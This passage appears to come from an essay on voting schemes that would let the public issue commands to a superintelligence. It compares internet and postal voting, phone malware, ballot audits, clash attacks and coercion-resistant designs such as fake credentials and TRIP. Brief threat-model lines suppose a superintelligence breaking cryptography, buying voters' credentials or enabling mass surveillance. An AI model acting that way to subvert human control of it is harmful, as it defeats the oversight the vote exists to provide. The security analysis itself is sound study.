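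A single issuer could secretly create 200,001 extra credentials for itself. Observers could not find the false voters by visiting a sample, because the scheme hides who voted. Publishing the names of everyone who had received a credential would cap ballots at 13 million, but with 3 million abstentions, the 200,001 false ballots would fit under that cap.

The proposal assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. A superintelligence might break that cryptography by finding new mathematics. It might not need to pass as a person, because it could pay real people to collect their credentials and hand them over.

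## Casting a ballot that the voter can check

A voter who holds a valid credential can mark her ballot in a supervised booth, post it from home or send it over the internet. This choice determines who can tamper with the ballot before the count, and how many ballots one attacker can reach.

### Booth, post or internet

A voter marks a paper ballot alone in a booth and drops it into a box that officials and observers from both sides can watch. An attacker who wants to alter many ballots needs people in many polling stations. If each corrupt official could swap 50 ballots unnoticed, the attacker would need about 2,000 of them to reverse the result in the ten-million example, and at least one would almost certainly reveal the fraud.

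A voter cannot follow her paper ballot after she casts it. Koitmäe, Willemson and Vinkel say in *Vote Secrecy and Voter Feedback in Remote* that this usually causes no trouble where people trust the officials, but can where they don't. Voting at a booth also takes time. If each trip takes half an hour, 10 million voters spend 5 million hours on one vote and 260 million hours a year on weekly votes. Anyone who wants frequent commands will therefore want people to vote from home.

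Postal voting needs no new equipment, and voters already know what the ballot looks like. Estonians who vote by post seal the ballot in an inner envelope, put that in an outer one with their name and identification code, and send it to one of the country's foreign missions. Anyone who handles the envelopes on the way can delay, open or replace them, and nobody can stop a relative from watching the voter fill in the ballot.

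Internet voting is faster and lets voters use cryptographic checks. Estonia has held binding votes online since 2005, and Switzerland has run more than 300 federal trials, according to *An open engine for checking ballots* by Kiniry and Zimmerman, who develop voting software.

Some researchers consider internet voting more secure than postal voting. *Comparing security levels of postal and Internet voting* (Vakarjuk, Snetkov and Willemson, 2024) compares the two as Estonia runs them. *End-To-End Verifiable Internet Voting with Partially Private Bulletin Boards* (Farzaliyev and Willemson, 2026) cites this work as semi-formal proof that postal voting has "strictly weaker security guarantees".

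*A Comparison-Based Methodology for the Security Assurance of Novel Systems* (Vakarjuk and Laud, 2024) explains how to compare the security of an internet voting system with that of a postal one. The analyst lists every point in each system where an attacker could read, change or block something. For each attack on the internet system, she looks for an attack on the postal system that is no harder and does at least as much damage. If she always finds one, the internet system is at least as secure. Vakarjuk and Laud report that serious attacks on Estonian internet votes may require information from several parties, whereas an attacker can carry out some serious attacks on postal votes by corrupting only one party.

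The comparison covers only vote casting and assumes Estonia's identity cards. The researchers work at Cybernetica, a company that helped build the Estonian system.

Four US federal agencies, including the FBI, reached the opposite ranking by considering how many votes one attacker could change. The campaign group Verified Voting (2026) cites their assessment in a letter to Maryland legislators. An attacker has to intercept mailed ballots one by one, which limits him to small numbers, but over the internet he could change large numbers from anywhere in the world.

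Both findings can be right. Replacing one envelope may be easier than forging one Estonian online ballot. But 100,001 envelopes pass through many hands, while one piece of malware can reach 100,001 phones. An attacker who wants to control a superintelligence needs to change many ballots, so the agencies' ranking matters more here.

The agencies rate sending blank ballots electronically as low risk, but returning marked ones electronically as high risk even with precautions. Officials could therefore email a blank ballot for the voter to print, mark and post. Printing marked ballots after they arrive over the internet protects votes much less. Free Speech For People's *Misleading claims from Bradley Tusk and Mobile Voting Project* (2026) points out that an attacker can change a vote before it is printed, so the paper records the attacker's choice.

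### What an infected phone can do

An attacker who controls the device that encrypts a vote does not need to break the encryption. Suppose Anna wants to vote for a command, but her phone has malware. The election uses the small ElGamal numbers from earlier, with 8 as the public key.

1. Anna taps "for", and the screen shows "for".
2. The malware encrypts a 0 instead of a 1. With 3 as the random number, the ballot becomes (10, 6) instead of (10, 7).
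3. The malware attaches the usual proof that the ballot contains a permitted value, which it does.
4. Anna enters her credential, which authorises the false ballot.
5. The screen thanks her for voting for the command.

Every later check passes. Anna finds her ballot on the bulletin board, and the trustees prove that they counted it correctly. She cannot see that the malware encrypted the wrong vote, because the encryption that keeps others from reading her ballot also keeps her from reading it.

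*Modelling Threats of a Voting Method*, by Heiberg and Willemson, describes how a student wrote demonstration malware that could deprive a person of her vote in 2011, when 24.3% of Estonia's voters cast their ballots online. To detect such malware, a voter needs evidence that the malware cannot forge.

### Opening a trial ballot

The cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed that the voter test her phone by surprise. His method, known as the Benaloh challenge, works as follows.

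1. Anna chooses "for". Her phone encrypts the vote and displays a short code computed from the encrypted ballot, which fixes the ballot's contents.
2. The phone asks her whether to cast this ballot or audit it.
3. If she audits it, the phone has to reveal the random number it used. She enters that number on a different device, which repeats the encryption and compares the results.
4. She discards the audited ballot and makes a new one. She can audit as many ballots as she likes before she casts one.

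Suppose the malware has produced (10, 6). To pass the audit, it needs a random number that turns a vote for the command into (10, 6). Of the numbers from 1 to 22, only 3 gives 10 as the first value. But 3 turns a vote for the command into (10, 7), so the malware fails the audit.

The audit directly tests only the ballot that Anna throws away, but it also gives her evidence about the ballot she casts, because the malware had to encrypt each ballot before she revealed whether she would audit or cast it. If she decides by coin toss each time, malware that switches her first ballot has a 50% chance of being exposed. *Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites game-theoretic work finding that simple random strategies like this are close to the best available.

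The test is weaker when voters audit in predictable ways. If everyone who audits does so exactly once, malware can encrypt the first ballot correctly and switch the second without being detected. But voters who never audit cast their first ballot, so this malware would leave their votes unchanged. An attacker would probably do better to switch first ballots and accept that a few audits will detect it.

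Anna has to discard the audited ballot because its random number would work as a receipt if she cast it. A vote buyer learns nothing from the discarded ballot, but he can still get a receipt if he persuades her to vote with altered software that saves the random number of the ballot she casts.

Probably very few voters would perform a Benaloh challenge. Andrew Appel's *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that 93% of voters who use a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot don't look at the printout carefully enough to notice a changed vote. A Benaloh challenge is more work than reading a printout, because the voter needs a second device and must be willing to throw away a ballot that looks good, so 7% is probably an optimistic guess for the share who would do it.

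### Codes on a printed card

The Swiss method sends the evidence by post.

1. Before the vote, each voter receives a printed card with a different code for each answer and a separate confirmation code. Anna's card might show 4821 for "for" and 7305 for "against". Everyone else's card has different numbers.
2. Anna votes on her phone, which encrypts her choice and sends it in. Several servers jointly work out the code for the encrypted choice, without any of them learning what it is.
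3. Her phone displays the code. If it is 4821, she types in the confirmation code, and the servers accept the ballot.
4. If she sees any other number, she does not confirm and votes on paper instead.

Malware that encrypts "against" gets 7305 back from the servers but needs to display 4821, which it has never received. With four-digit codes, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. This protection works only if the servers' calculation is sound. In 2017 researchers found that in CHVote, a protocol designed for Swiss elections, a dishonest device could obtain the code for one answer while encrypting another. The designers fixed the flaw in a later version.

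An attacker can also try to get the codes. Malware could prompt Anna to type in her whole card "to activate" it. Or the attacker could bribe someone at the printing works to copy the codes, and the malware would then always display the right one.

Voters also need to receive their cards to use the check. If 13 million people are on the roll and 2% of the cards go missing, 260,000 people cannot use it, which is more than the 200,000 votes that separate the two sides. Weekly votes would need 676 million cards a year.

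The card gives a vote buyer fairly good evidence of how Anna voted, because she can show him both the card and the code on her screen. She could fake photographs of them, so a careful buyer would insist on watching her vote, or collect her card and login and vote himself.

Comparing two numbers is easier than auditing a ballot, and Anna needs the card anyway because the confirmation code is on it. But she can type in that code without comparing the numbers. The servers record only that she confirmed, so election officials cannot count how many voters compared them. CITP notes that research has repeatedly shown that voters don't carefully check on paper what they chose on screen. If thousands of people are careless, a hacked app can change thousands of votes.

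### Checking on a second device

Estonian voters can check the ballot that the server actually holds.

1. Anna votes on her computer. The voting application encrypts her choice, and her identity card signs the encrypted ballot.
2. The application sends the ballot to the server and displays a QR code, which contains the random number.
3. She scans the code with a checking app on her phone. The app fetches the encrypted ballot from the server and tries every possible vote with that random number until one matches.

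If the malware on her computer sent (10, 6), the checking app finds that 3 and a vote against the command produce exactly this pair, and it displays "against". Unlike a Benaloh challenge, this check covers the real ballot.

This check fails if the attacker has infected both devices. It also covers only the moment when Anna scans the code. Estonia lets people replace an online vote, so malware that has recorded her PIN could cast a second ballot after she finishes checking, if her identity card is still in the reader. Officials could guard against this by sending her a message through another channel whenever a ballot arrives in her name.

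A vote buyer can ask to scan Anna's QR code and see how she voted. But she can vote again after he leaves, and he will not know as long as he cannot see the list of submitted ballots. That gives Estonia another reason not to publish the ballots. Farzaliyev and Willemson propose adding a public board with verifiable information about each submission, so that outsiders can still check the private list.

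Only a few per cent of Estonia's online voters have used the check, although the app is free and the check takes a minute or two.

### What a thousand alarms would mean

Suppose everyone in the ten-million example votes by phone, and malware switches 100,001 votes. If 1% of voters check, about 1,000 people will find that their vote has changed. The attacker can lower this number by not attacking phones that have a checking app. If only one in 1,000 targeted voters checks, about 100 will raise an alarm, which is still hard to overlook.

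Officials then have to decide whether to believe the alarms. One thousand of the command's opponents, or one in 4,900 of them, could raise the same number of alarms in an honest election by lying. Voters can also raise false alarms by mistake. If 1% of all voters check their ballots, that is 100,000 people, and if 1% of those tapped the wrong answer or misremember what they tapped, they will raise 1,000 alarms without any malware.

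In *Dispute Resolution in Voting*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid call a dispute between a voter and the authority resolvable if any third party can determine unambiguously who is right. If Anna's phone is infected, no third party can do this, because only Anna knows what she tapped.

A voter can sometimes prove that an election official cheated. Rojjha and colleagues propose a protocol in which she splits her vote into shares and sends each official an encoded share. The officials scramble the shares further and post them, and she can then either cast the vote or audit it. In an audit, each official must send her the number he used for the scrambling. If that number does not match what he posted, she publishes the evidence. Rojjha and colleagues say that their protocol works even if voters' devices are untrustworthy. But in the steps they describe, the audit compares the posted shares with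 what her device sent, so it would not detect a phone that encoded the wrong vote from the start.

If officials ignore the alarms, a real attack succeeds. If they cancel the election whenever 1,000 people complain, any 1,000 people can block any command by lying, and the command's opponents may be as satisfied with a cancelled vote as with a victory.

A better rule would let anyone who complains vote again on paper in a booth, with the paper ballot replacing the online one. Officials would not need to know who was telling the truth, because a liar would still have only one vote. But this corrects only the votes of people who checked, and the attacker can compensate by switching more votes.

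| Share of voters who check | Votes the attacker must switch | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101,012 | 1,010 |
| 7% | 107,528 | 7,527 |
| 20% | 125,002 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 200,002 | 100,001 |

At 1%, the paper ballots force him to make only 1,011 extra switches. To correct the votes of everyone who did not check, officials would have to rerun the whole election on paper. Liars could still force a rerun, but they would gain only a delay. That is tolerable if the command can wait, but a delay may be all its opponents want if the command is meant to stop an epidemic.

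Officials could get better evidence by testing phones themselves. Before voting ends, observers from both sides could visit 1,000 randomly chosen voters who have not yet voted. Each voter would prepare a ballot for the command on her own phone and open it on the observers' device. An attacker who cannot tell in advance who supports the command must infect about 2% of phones to switch 100,001 of the 5.1 million supporting votes, so the observers would expect to find about 20 false ballots. Malware might detect the test, for example from the voter's past audits, so visits should be unannounced and include people who have never audited.

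### The dispute over VoteSecure

In November 2025 the American company Free & Fair released VoteSecure, open-source cryptographic software for voting by phone. Bradley Tusk, who campaigns for phone voting, sponsored it through his Mobile Voting Foundation. Free & Fair describes it as a protocol and a software library, "not a complete voting system". A voter checks her encrypted ballot on a second device before casting it, then uses a tracking code to find it on the public record.

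In January 2026, 21 computer scientists responded with a joint statement, CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. Several of them helped develop the theory of verifiable elections, including Ronald Rivest, who introduced software independence with Wack. They write that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure, because malware on phones, servers or election office computers could let a very small number of people change any or all votes.

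They also argue that verification adds no useful security, because few voters will check, those who catch the system cheating cannot prove it, and malware can corrupt the checking app. Receipt-free systems are complicated, and the best-known ones test only ballots that the voter then discards, which most people find baffling.

If officials are ready to rerun a vote on paper, real alarms can prevent a false result from taking effect, so the claim that verification adds nothing useful is too strong. But the scientists are right that, without that fallback, officials could do little with a few thousand unproven complaints.

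The statement makes two specific charges against VoteSecure, one of which concerns vote buying. VoteSecure lets a voter check a ballot and then cast that same ballot. The checking app has to run on another device, often her own PC, where she can install software that extracts the random number. A buyer can use that number to confirm how she voted, and could automate the whole purchase over the internet.

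The statement's other charge, that a flaw lets an attacker steal votes, rests on *Clash attacks on the VoteSecure voting and verification process*, by Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) explain the general idea in *Clash Attacks on the Verifiability of E-Voting Systems*. Dishonest machines give different voters the same receipt, much like the shared aliases in Helios. Suppose Anna and Boris both support the command, and malware makes their phones show the same tracking code. The malware posts one ballot for the command under that code, which both voters find, and casts the other ballot against it under a code that neither knows.

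An attacker who paired up 200,002 supporters in this way could switch 100,001 votes, and every voter who looked up her code would find a ballot there. This is easy in a yes-or-no vote because millions of people cast identical ballots. Printing each voter's name beside her ballot would expose the attack but weaken coercion resistance.

Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free & Fair had already answered earlier criticism, writing, according to the statement, that they differed from their critics mainly in "assumptions about what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The scientists take this to mean that the developers accept all the criticisms and know of no better method, but the developers concede less than that in the quoted words. Kiniry and Zimmerman set out their position more fully in *An open engine for checking ballots*, where they compare VoteSecure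 to an engine around which a vendor still has to build the car.

Their account answers some of the objections. Appel objected that malware on a phone could corrupt both the voting app and the checking app, but checking on a second device prevents this unless the attacker infects both devices. Appel replies that using another computer is far too much to expect of voters. That may well be true of most voters, but it doesn't weaken the check for those who do it. Kiniry and Zimmerman also report that independent researchers found three faults in the first releases, which versions 1.1 and 1.1.1 corrected. They don't name the faults, so it is unclear whether the clash attack was one of them. They acknowledge that VoteSecure is incomplete and that no public election has used it. Tusk's publicity was less careful. Free Speech For People reports that the city of Anchorage sent him a cease-and-desist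 letter over claims that the city would soon use the system.

Kiniry and Zimmerman concede the point about low rates of checking. They write that the checks are voluntary and protect the election only if voters carry them out, and they leave it to vendors to make checking easy. They also leave the rules for how officials should investigate and remedy failed checks to the complete system. Tusk similarly said on NPR that every jurisdiction wants to handle disputes in its own way. Appel objects that no known method works, so jurisdictions have nothing to choose from. They could at least let complainants vote again on paper, but most of the stolen votes would stay in the count.

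Kiniry and Zimmerman's best argument is that remote voting already exists. Some American military and overseas voters return marked ballots by email or fax, and VoteSecure would give them checks they now lack. But the argument is weak for a vote on commands to a superintelligence, because nobody has to hold that vote online.

Their account does not answer the charge about vote buying. They explain that the tracking code refers to an encrypted ballot and that the published evidence does not reveal who cast which vote. Even if both statements are true, a voter can still extract the random number on her own PC and sell it.

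## Letting voters defy a coercer

A voter under threat has to mislead the coercer about how she voted, whereas a voter who sells her vote wants the buyer to know. The voting system can make deceiving a coercer easy or impossible. The usual standard of comparison is the polling booth.

Suppose Anna supports a command and her employer threatens to dismiss her unless she votes against it. At a polling station, officials send her into the booth alone. She marks "for", drops the folded ballot into the box, and tells her employer that she marked "against". He cannot check, so she can vote as she likes. The officials make everyone vote in private, so she doesn't have to ask for privacy, which he might forbid her to do.

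If Anna can take a phone into the booth, her employer can still demand a photograph of her marked ballot. He can also stand outside the polling station and see whether she goes in, so the booth does not protect her from an order to stay at home.

When people vote from home, a coercer such as an employer can be in the room watching. Designers of remote voting schemes therefore try to let voters deceive the coercer, usually by giving them fake credentials or letting them vote again later.

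### Fake credentials

Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2002) proposed the first of these methods in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*. It lets Anna give a coercer a credential that seems to work but casts votes that don't count.

1. A registrar checks Anna's identity and gives her a credential, which is a long secret number. He publishes an encrypted copy beside her name on the roll.
2. When her employer demands the credential, she makes up another number. He cannot test it, because the system accepts ballots with any credential.
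3. A ballot contains an encrypted vote, an encrypted credential and proofs that the voter formed both properly. It carries no name. The employer votes against the command with the fake credential. Anna votes for it with the real one when he is away, using a channel that hides who sent the ballot.
4. After voting closes, the trustees test every pair of ballots to see whether both contain the same credential. If so, they keep only one, for example the later.
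5. Several servers in turn re-encrypt and shuffle the remaining ballots, so that nobody can follow a ballot from the board to the count. They also shuffle the encrypted credentials from the roll.
6. The trustees compare each ballot's credential with the shuffled roll and discard any ballot without a match. This removes the employer's.
7. They decrypt the votes that are left.

*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) explains that the results of every stage go on the bulletin board, so observers can check that the trustees discarded only duplicates and fakes.

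The trustees have to compare two encrypted credentials without decrypting either. The earlier ElGamal example, with 6 as the private key and remainders after division by 23, shows how. Suppose Anna's real credential is 4. It is encrypted on the roll as (10, 1), using the random number 3, and on her ballot as (20, 18), using the random number 5. The trustees divide the second pair by the first, number by number, and get (2, 18). To decrypt this, they raise 2 to the power 6, which leaves 18, and look for the number that leaves 18 when multiplied by 18. The answer is 1, so the credentials match.

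If the employer's ballot contains the fake credential 9, encrypted as (20, 6), the division gives (2, 6). This is an encryption of 8 rather than 1, so the credentials differ. Before decrypting, the trustees raise both numbers in the pair to a secret power. A 1 stays a 1, but the 8 becomes some other number, and they learn nothing about either credential from it.

The scheme by Juels and colleagues needs only an anonymous channel for casting votes, an advantage they stressed over earlier schemes, which needed a channel nobody could tap. Registration still needs an untappable channel, because an employer who reads the real credential as it arrives will not accept a fake.

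Casting a ballot anonymously is also hard. Civitas, a 2008 implementation of the scheme, relies on Tor, a network that passes each message through several computers to hide its origin. *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017) argues that this does not prevent timing attacks. If the employer has ordered Anna to abstain and sees her computer send something just before an anonymous ballot appears on the board, he can guess that the ballot is hers.

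### The coercion game

Cryptographers define coercion resistance precisely with a game. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses roughly the following version.

1. The coercer chooses Anna and gives her orders. He may demand her credential, dictate her vote or forbid her to vote.
2. A referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, Anna obeys and hands over her real credential. On tails, she hands over a fake and casts her own vote in a private moment.
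3. The coercer uses whatever she gave him, watches the bulletin board and sees the result.
4. He guesses whether the coin showed heads or tails.

A system passes if it meets two conditions. Anna's intended vote must almost always count when she disobeys. The coercer must also be hardly better at guessing whether she obeyed than he would be in an ideal election that showed him only the result.

The comparison is with an ideal election because any election result reveals something about the votes. If the coercer orders Anna to vote for a candidate whom nobody else supports, a total of zero shows that she disobeyed. In a yes-or-no vote by 10 million people, the result reveals very little. If the coercer knows only that each of the other voters has a 51% chance of supporting the command, he can use the total to guess whether Anna obeyed, and he will be right about 50.013% of the time. With 100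 voters, he would be right about 54% of the time.

A coercer's threat is weaker the less accurately he can guess whether the voter obeyed. Suppose the employer dismisses Anna whenever he concludes that she disobeyed. If he is right half the time, she runs the same risk whether she obeys or not, so the threat gives her no reason to obey. If he is right 80% of the time, obeying cuts her risk of dismissal from 80% to 20%.

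The original scheme has trouble meeting this standard. Keeler and Smyth report that Juels and colleagues' definition seems to need fixing before any system can satisfy it. Véronique Cortier and co-authors also found a statistical leak in how the trustees remove ballots, which matters when people vote more than once. The board shows how many ballots the trustees discarded at each stage. In a small election where almost nobody casts fake ballots, an employer who votes with Anna's credential might notice one more ballot discarded as fake than usual. According to Qiao and colleagues, Cortier's fix needs even more computing than the original scheme.

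The original scheme already needs far too much computation. Ten million ballots make about 50 trillion pairs to compare, and checking the ballots against the 13 million credentials on the roll takes up to 130 trillion more tests. In *TRIP*, Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) timed Civitas on small elections and extrapolated that it would take 1,768 years to count one million voters' ballots on a server with 128 processor cores. The work grows with the square of the number of ballots, so ten million would take 100 times as long. Dividing the ballots into groups makes the count faster, but each voter then hides among fewer people.

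Opponents of a command could also use the slow count to block it without winning the vote. Since the system accepts ballots with any credential, they could post 90 million fakes, which would multiply the number of pairs by 100 and might make the count impossible to finish. Later schemes reduce the work of counting. In Athena, which Keeler and Smyth describe, the work grows only in proportion to the number of ballots.

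### Voting again

Estonia relies on letting people replace their online votes. The last online vote counts unless the voter also casts a paper vote in person, which overrides all the online ones. Anna needs no fake credential and has only one rule to remember.

Bernhard and colleagues found the same approach in Norway and Utah but were unsure whether it reduces coercion at all. The employer can arrive just before voting closes, or keep Anna's identity card until the polls close. About 98% of Estonia's online voters cast only one ballot, though presumably most of them face no coercion.

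Re-voting protects Anna only if her employer cannot see that she did it. Estonia hides this by not publishing the ballots. Deniable vote updating aims to conceal who voted again even when the ballots are published. DeVoS, for example, divides the voting period into rounds. If Anna doesn't vote in a round, a trusted party re-encrypts her previous ballot, which then looks just like a new one. Qiao and colleagues point out that voters can still sell their votes in this system. Other researchers later found flaws in the assumptions behind VoteAgain, another such design.

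FiltrumVote (Kimura, Leskow et al., 2026, preprint) tries to make deniable vote updating both fast and publicly verifiable. Voters can cast several ballots, and only the last one counts. The time needed to remove the others grows only slightly faster than their number. A standard computer can produce all the zero-knowledge proofs for one million votes in less than five hours, so ten million would take about two days at that speed. But Anna still has to vote after her employer's final visit for her own choice to count.

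MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) avoids this problem if Anna can act before the coercer does. Its developers built it for Ethereum, a public blockchain on which groups vote on matters such as how to spend shared funds. Each voter registers a key and signs her encrypted votes with it. She can replace the key by sending an encrypted message, and votes she then signs with the old key don't count. If Anna changes her key in private, she can let her employer watch her vote with the old one. But an employer who gets the key first can change it himself and lock her out.

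PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026), a survey by the team that develops MACI, says MACI is coercion-resistant, but it defines coercion resistance as receipt-freeness, a weaker property. It also acknowledges that MACI depends on a single coordinator, who decrypts every vote. The coordinator must prove that the total is correct, so he cannot falsify it, but he can refuse to publish a result he dislikes. In a vote on a command to a superintelligence, one bribed coordinator could tell a coercer how everyone voted, or block the command by losing his key.

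### Why a shared secret is necessary

Loki, which Giustolisi and co-authors proposed in 2024, was supposed to protect Anna even if her employer coerced her at the last minute, without making her store a secret credential.

1. Each voter has a row of encrypted ballots on the bulletin board. A voting server adds ballots of its own to every row. These are re-encrypted copies of the voter's last vote, so the length of a row should not show how often she voted.
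2. Anna remembers which positions in her row she filled freely. Each new ballot includes this list of positions, encrypted for the server.
3. If the list is right, the server accepts the ballot as hers. If her employer demands the list, she gives him a wrong one, and the server ignores the ballots he casts with it.
4. After every ballot, the server adds a copy of her last free vote. The row therefore ends with her own choice, even if the employer voted after her.

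Qiao and colleagues found that the employer can guess the list. If Anna's row has one ballot, it is either hers or the server's, so only two lists are possible. If the row has two ballots and she has voted at most once, three lists are possible. The employer casts one ballot for each possible list, and the server accepts the one with the right list.

Using figures from Estonia's 2021 local elections, Qiao and colleagues calculated that about 84% of rows would contain fewer than three ballots. An employer with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80.5% of the time. An attacker could reverse the result in the ten-million example by coercing about 124,200 of the command's supporters in this way. The coerced voters could not undo this afterwards, because the server would have added the coercer's ballot to its record of free votes and would reject the lists they remembered.

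Loki also doesn't hide whether a voter obeyed an order to abstain. The server adds at least one ballot to every row. If a row ends up with only one ballot, not counting the copy that follows it, that ballot must be the server's, so the employer knows that Anna abstained.

Qiao and colleagues then proved that the problem goes beyond Loki. In a broad class of systems, which they believe includes all known coercion-resistant designs, a voter can have her private moment at any time she likes only if she and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. If Anna's employer votes first and she votes second, the server must count the second ballot. If she votes first and he votes second, it must count the first. But if he can find out everything Anna knows, he can do in the second case exactly what she did in the first. The server then cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must count the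 wrong ballot in one of them.

CR-Loki, a repaired version of Loki, gives each voter a secret credential in advance, and she hands the employer a fake one. This brings back the fake credentials that Loki was meant to replace. CR-Loki counts votes faster than the scheme of Juels and colleagues but requires more trust in the authorities.

A similar argument applies to receipts. Suppose the coercer can read every message between Anna and the authorities, and the ballots on the board determine the result, so that anyone can verify it. Her ballot then depends only on her vote, her secrets and her random numbers, and it can count for only one side. She can therefore prove which side by revealing her secrets and random numbers. To be able to lie to the coercer, she must have received something through a channel he cannot read.

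Verifiability also limits how long a vote can stay secret. If the ballots on the board determine the result, and Anna could have abstained, then the ballots without hers also determine a result. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out both totals and subtract to find her vote. Systems with everlasting privacy avoid this only by using ballots that fit either vote, so the integrity of their count depends on a calculation being too hard to carry out. Officials therefore have to decide whether they are more afraid of a superintelligence reading old ballots after the vote or forging the count during it.

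### A private moment at the registration office

TRIP uses registration as Anna's guaranteed private moment. TRIP is the registration part of Votegral, an online voting system from a group led by researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. A voter visits an office once, gets a real credential and as many fake ones as she wants, and then votes from home in several elections.

The office has to prove to Anna that her credential is real. Otherwise, a corrupt registrar could give her a fake, keep the real one and vote in her name. But if she could take the proof home, her employer could demand to see it.

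The solution is to make the proof depend on the order of events. In the test with the colour-blind friend, a person who could not see colours could still give the right answer every time if the friend announced in advance whether he would swap the balls. Only the people in the room would know whether he had announced it, because a written record of the questions and answers would look the same in both cases. TRIP prints such a record on every credential.

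1. Anna leaves her phone outside, if the office requires it, and shows her papers. An official gives her a ticket, which she scans at a kiosk in a privacy booth.
2. The kiosk prints a symbol and a code that commits it to certain secret numbers.
3. She picks any envelope with the same symbol from a large supply and scans the code on it. This code is the question, and the kiosk could not have known it in advance.
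4. The kiosk prints two more codes, which contain the answer. She puts the slip into the envelope and marks it, for example with an R.
5. To make a fake, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole slip at once. Since it already knows the question, it can invent a proof that looks valid.
6. On the way out, she shows an official any one of the credentials. The code he scans is the same on all of them.
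7. At home she activates the real credential on a device she trusts and throws the paper away. If her employer learns that she marks the real one with an R, she can put that letter on a fake next time and write RR on the real one.

A corrupt registrar might fill the booth with envelopes that all carry the same code. To catch this, voters' devices check for duplicates when they activate the credentials.

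The code that the official scans holds an encrypted copy of the real credential's public key. At the count, the servers shuffle the ballots and these encrypted keys and disguise both with the same secret calculation. Only a real ballot then has the same value as one of the keys, so the servers do not have to test every pair of ballots. The trial version took about 25 hours to count a million ballots, while the Swiss Post system, which has no coercion resistance, took 27. The dissertation *Votegral* gives about 14 hours for a version that accepts only ballots with credentials from the registrar, a restriction that also stops outsiders from flooding the board. At these speeds, counting ten million ballots would take one such server six to ten days, so weekly votes would need several servers.

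### What the user study found

*E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of TRIP on 150 passers-by, recruited over three months in a suburban park in Boston. Participants watched a video, registered at a kiosk and cast a mock, non-political vote on a phone that the researchers supplied. In the main group, 120 people used both real and fake credentials, and the researchers called the fakes "test credentials". The other 30 formed a control group that saw no fakes.

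- 96% of the 120 understood what the fakes were for, and 53% said they would make some in a real election.
- 87% of all participants created their credentials without help, and 83% both created them and used them correctly.
- 10% of the 120 voted with a fake credential by mistake.
- Participants gave the system an average usability score of 70.4, slightly above the industry average of 68.
- 22% said that they had experienced coercion or vote buying themselves or knew directly of a case. This group trusted the system about as much as paper ballots marked by hand in person.

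The mistakes are the most worrying result. A voter who confuses her credentials loses her vote, and the system cannot warn her, because a warning would reveal to a coercer that he held a fake. If 10% of the voters on each side made this mistake in the ten-million example, the command would still win by 180,000 votes. If 12% of its supporters and 8% of its opponents made it, the command would lose, 4,488,000 to 4,508,000. Only 12 people in the study made the mistake, so the true rate is uncertain. Practice might lower it, but years between registrations could raise it.

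The researchers also set some kiosks to cheat by issuing only fakes. Of the participants who had received security education, 47% noticed and reported this, compared with 10% of the others. Even at the 10% rate, a cheating kiosk would have about a 0.5% chance of deceiving 50 voters without being reported. Officials can follow up these reports more easily than complaints about infected phones, since they can send ordinary voters to the same kiosk and ask them what order it printed the codes in.

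The study's facilitators asked participants to vote with their real credential, and nobody pressured them to give it up. The study also did not follow participants over time, so it cannot show whether people remember months later which credential is real. *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections*, Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer's record of a 2025 research seminar, includes a working group's conclusion that testing such systems under realistic stress is exceptionally hard.

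### When the deception fails

A voter can give a coercer a fake credential only if she has already made one, and on the study's figures, 47% of voters would not make any. If someone first threatened such a voter years later, she would have to choose between giving him the real credential and going back to the office for a fake one. He might learn of the second visit by opening her post, because the office notifies voters of every registration.

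The coercer can also forbid the voter to register. Votegral lists each registration on the public board, in some versions by name, so he can check whether she obeyed. If registration for online voting is optional, she may still be able to vote at a polling station, but he can watch whether she goes in.

A coercer who cannot tell real credentials from fakes may not accept any that Anna gives him. He may demand a second and then a third, and she cannot prove that she has given him everything, because she could always have made another. Cryptography protects her only if he gives up once he sees that threats will not get him reliable information. But he may be violent for other reasons, or claim to have a machine that identifies fakes, and a frightened voter could believe him.

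Some voters cannot hide a piece of paper. If Anna expects men to search her as she leaves the office, an optional feature lets her assign her vote to a political party while she is in the booth and leave with only fake credentials. The party's ballot then counts for more. Officials publish how many voters made this choice, which is evidence of coercion. The party might not vote as she would have on a particular command.

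A dishonest registrar can learn from the kiosk which credential is real and tell a coercer. Merino and colleagues argue that only voters under coercion have to trust the kiosk to keep this secret, and that other voters can verify the election without trusting it. Civitas instead splits each credential among several registrars, so that no single registrar knows all of it. But voters cannot safely collect these shares on their own devices, since a coercer could order them to record the registration. An earlier paper by Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) concluded that it was impractical to expect people to carry paper shares from one office to another.

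The kiosk protects nobody if the government that runs the registration offices is also the coercer, which would be common in a worldwide vote on a superintelligence. If 51% of a country's voters supported the command and its government could force all of those supporters to switch, the country would need only about 196,000 voters, 2% of the total, to reverse the result in the ten-million example.

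### Voters who are never alone

Every scheme in this section works only if Anna is alone at least once. With re-voting, she must be alone after the coercer leaves and before the vote closes. With fake credentials, she must be alone at registration and again for a minute or two in each election. The seminar's working group considered a voter who can never get away from the coercer and concluded that the most she can do is annul her vote.

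A state that can read phones, cameras and network traffic could watch a voter continuously, whereas an employer or a husband has to sleep and go to work. The state could see Anna activate her credential, record what she types, and notice an encrypted message leaving her home. Until now, the work needed to watch millions of people closely has limited this kind of surveillance. A superintelligence could remove that limit, and whoever already controls one could use it to watch people vote on its next command.

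Such a coercer might not need to see Anna's vote. He could ask her whether she had handed over her real credential and have the system judge from her face and voice whether she was lying. If it were right 80% of the time, she would have the same reason to obey as if the voting software had leaked. The formal game does not cover this because it measures only what the coercer learns from the election.

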